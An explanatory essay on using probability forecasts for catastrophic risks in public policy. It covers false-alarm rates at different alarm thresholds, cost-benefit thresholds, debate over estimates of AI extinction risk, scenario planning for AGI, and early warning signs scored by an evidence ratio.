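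Tetlock and colleagues propose that forecasters get as good as they can at telling real threats from harmless ones, and that policymakers decide how readily to sound the alarm. A lower threshold for the alarm catches more real threats but also causes more false alarms. The middle columns of the table show Tetlock and colleagues' illustrative figures, which are loosely based on tournament results. The last column applies them to a kind of threat that is real in one case out of 1,000.

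| | Real threats caught | Harmless cases that trigger the alarm | False alarms per real threat caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, high threshold | 50% | 16% | 320 |
| Superforecasters, medium threshold | 84% | 50% | 595 |
| Superforecasters, low threshold | 99% | 90% | 908 |
| Regular forecasters, high threshold | 50% | 31% | 619 |
| Regular forecasters, medium threshold | 84% | 67% | 797 |
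| Regular forecasters, low threshold | 99% | 96% | 969 |

In the first row, 16% of the 999 harmless cases, or about 160, trigger false alarms. The one real threat triggers an alarm half the time, so there are about 320 false alarms for each real threat caught. If half of the cases were real, as might happen in an ordinary tournament, the same forecasters would raise about one false alarm for every three real threats they caught.

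An alarm in the first row raises the chance that a threat is real from 0.1% to about 0.3%. That is useful information, but the threat is still almost certainly harmless. Better forecasters help most when the threshold is high. For each real threat caught, superforecasters raise about half as many false alarms as regular forecasters at the high threshold, but almost as many at the low threshold.

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 34 percentage points to both the share of real threats caught and the share of harmless cases that trigger the alarm. Each extra threat caught therefore comes with 999 extra false alarms, which is no better than choosing cases at random. A government should lower the threshold only if responding to a randomly chosen case would be worthwhile.

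These figures are probably too favourable, because they come from questions with middling probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of accuracy may become unstable, and eventually meaningless, for extreme events. A forecaster with no skill would raise 999 false alarms for every real threat, at any threshold.

Taleb and colleagues object to talking about false alarms at all. They think "false positive" is a useful term in medicine but not in insurance, and homeowners indeed don't regard a year without a fire as a false alarm. But homeowners buy insurance because the premium is a small fraction of the house's value, and they wouldn't if it were half the value every year. Whether 320 false alarms are too many likewise depends on how much each response costs and how much harm it could prevent.

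### When does a disagreement change the decision?

Suppose that acting costs *c* and would avoid a loss of *L* if the threat is real, which has probability *p*. Acting is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*

The table applies this rule to two advisers whose probabilities for a threat differ tenfold. Each measure would prevent a $10 trillion loss if the threat is real.

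| Cost of the measure | Probability needed to justify it | Adviser who says 0.1% | Adviser who says 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01% | Act | Act |
| $50 billion | 0.5% | Don't act | Act |
| $200 billion | 2% | Don't act | Don't act |

The disagreement affects only the second decision, because it is the only one where the probability needed to justify acting falls between the two estimates. The advisers can agree to take the cheap measure and reject the expensive one without settling whose estimate is right.

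Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. By this rule, the change would matter only for measures that cost between 15% and 17% of the loss they avoid, and there may be none. Tetlock and colleagues offer a better example, asking what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. That change would affect the decision on every measure costing between 1% and 10% of the loss it avoids, which could include large orders of masks and ventilators.

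People who disagree enormously about a probability can sometimes settle a decision by agreeing only on whether it is above or below a threshold. Karger and colleagues imagine two groups arguing about whether to restrict research that terrorists might misuse. One group puts the chance of catastrophe without restrictions at 0.1%, and the other puts it at 99.9%. They want the same things, and either group would change its mind at 1%, so they only need to agree on which side of 1% the probability falls.

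In their Normal Tech essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes whether policymakers put the risk of extinction from AI at 1% or 0.01%. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. A $1 billion research programme that removed a tenth of the risk would cost $125 per expected life saved at the higher estimate and $12,500 at the lower one. Rich countries often pay far more than that to save a life, so the programme would be worthwhile at either estimate.

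If halting AI development cost $10 trillion and removed all of the risk, the cost per expected life saved would be $125,000 at the higher estimate and $12.5 million at the lower one. In this case, the disagreement could easily determine whether a halt is justified, and a halt would also restrict people's freedom.

These examples assume that we know how much each policy would reduce the risk, but that may be as uncertain as the risk itself. If restricting AI made extinction more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe it would, a higher estimate of the danger would be no reason to restrict it. Karger and colleagues therefore want forecasters to estimate how much each policy would lower the risk if a government adopted it immediately. They would use reciprocal scoring to reward the forecasters, and policymakers could compare policies by how much risk each removes per dollar. But nobody can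 observe what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted.

### Can a disputed estimate justify public policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI, though they don't mind if companies and other private decision-makers use them. Their objection is about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and in a liberal democracy it should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The government can't explain a probability if the forecasters who produced it can't explain where it came from.

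They consider this especially important when a policy is expensive and burdens some people more than others. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would hurt the companies and individuals who benefit from them, in order to prevent a speculative future danger. They also warn that anyone who includes all the people who might ever live in a cost-benefit calculation will conclude that preventing extinction should always come first, however small the risk.

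One reply is that a government's decisions imply probabilities even if it refuses to state them. If it rejects a $50 billion measure that would prevent a $10 trillion loss, it is acting as though the threat has less than a 0.5% chance of being real. Tetlock and colleagues report the argument that calling a danger "compelling" is a hidden probability judgement, and that hiding such judgements helps demagogues.

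The arithmetic in this argument is right, but the argument doesn't fully answer the point about legitimacy. An implied probability may be just as hard to defend in public as a stated one, and governments usually need a better reason to forbid something than to allow it. That presumption is weaker when the activity endangers people who never agreed to the risk. For example, a factory owner isn't entitled to pollute a river just because experts disagree about how many people the pollution will kill.

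If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is also hard to see how anyone can know that a policy would raise it. The first reader to comment on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so sure that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader suggested also checking that those policies would do some good if the risk is high.

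In a footnote to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof is unequal because the people citing high estimates are the ones asking for restrictions. This argument is reasonable for restrictions, but it doesn't apply to funding research or testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, which restrict people much less. A median forecast of 3% is a poor justification for a ban. Evidence about what a system can do and how it could cause harm would be better, because critics can examine it.

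### Planning for several futures

Governments often prepare for dangers without agreeing on their probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating advanced AI this way. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the report in April, and language models wrote most of the text, directed by human researchers. The report is about when AGI will arrive, not extinction, but policymakers face a similar problem in both cases.

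Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 11 September 2001 even if they think such events are unlikely. They advise governments to use AI forecasts in the same way, to build scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not been adequately prepared for. Officials would then ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of arguing about the most likely date.

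Some preparations are useful in almost any scenario, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Other policies make sense only under certain assumptions. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense if AGI will arrive soon, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense if there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions and choose in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

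They advise against letting a trigger set off a policy automatically, because the right threshold is hard to define beforehand and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict. But they observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, without any dramatic change in policy. A trigger that leads only to a review may have just as little effect. Governments could make this less likely by deciding beforehand who must carry out the review and when the decision must be published.

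The report also describes the drawbacks of preparing too much. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones, and badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply. Nobody can count the inventions that such rules prevent. Sarma and colleagues point out that almost any precaution can look worthwhile if its supporters mention a big enough catastrophe.

Scenario planning makes exact probabilities less important, but it still requires rough estimates, because someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for and how to divide a limited budget among them. People also tend to overestimate the chance of a scenario they have just imagined in detail. The method works best for preparations that are cheap or that help in many scenarios, since those would be justified under the threshold rule even at low probabilities.

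### Early warning signs

Karger and colleagues suggest focusing on events that might come before a catastrophe. Researchers can score forecasts of a naval clash or an advance in AI within the next year or two, but not forecasts of extinction in 2100. If those earlier events make catastrophe more likely, good short-range forecasts could give policymakers time to act. Karger and colleagues cite economic models in which a series of short-range forecasts can replace a long-range one at acceptable cost if policymakers can keep adjusting their decisions.

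A forecast must also come early enough for people to act on it. Karger and colleagues treat a forecast's value as its accuracy multiplied by a measure of how much time it leaves for a response. A forecast of next month may be accurate but come too late, while a forecast of 2070 may be little better than a guess. They estimate, using figures they admit are guesswork, that the most useful forecasts look five to ten years ahead if accuracy fades quickly and 20 to 40 years ahead if it fades slowly.

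The hard part is choosing signs that are likely enough to be worth watching for and would change the risk enough to matter. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase the danger of a wider nuclear war, but Karger and colleagues put its chance below one in 100,000. They give deadly skirmishes in the South China Sea a 1–10% chance, but such clashes would barely change the long-term risk.

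They propose asking teams to arrange possible signs in a tree, in which each event changes the probability of the next. Other forecasters would then estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without each event. Karger and colleagues judge a sign by its *evidence ratio*:

evidence ratio = difference between the average forecasts with and without the event / typical spread among forecasters

Suppose forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12% on average if AI passes a demanding test by 2030, and at 4% if it doesn't. If their individual estimates typically vary by four percentage points in each case, the ratio is the eight-point gap divided by four, or 2. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would have a ratio close to zero, because the result would not change anyone's estimate. Good signs are hard to find, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's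 2023 study of AI risk, the researchers expected one of the best questions to narrow a typical disagreement by only about 5%.

The ratio measures how much forecasters think an event matters, and they could all be wrong. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective way to check whether people are choosing good early warning signs. Asking other forecasters to rate the signs may catch careless choices, but not a mistaken theory that everyone shares.

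Tetlock and colleagues cite Covid-19 as a disaster preceded by many warnings, which grew stronger in autumn 2019. To know how useful those warnings were, we would need to know how often similar ones had appeared without a pandemic following. Researchers can find this out for diseases because there have been many outbreaks, most of which remained small. They can't do the same for a danger that has never occurred, so they have to choose which warning signs to watch for based on a theory of how the disaster would happen.
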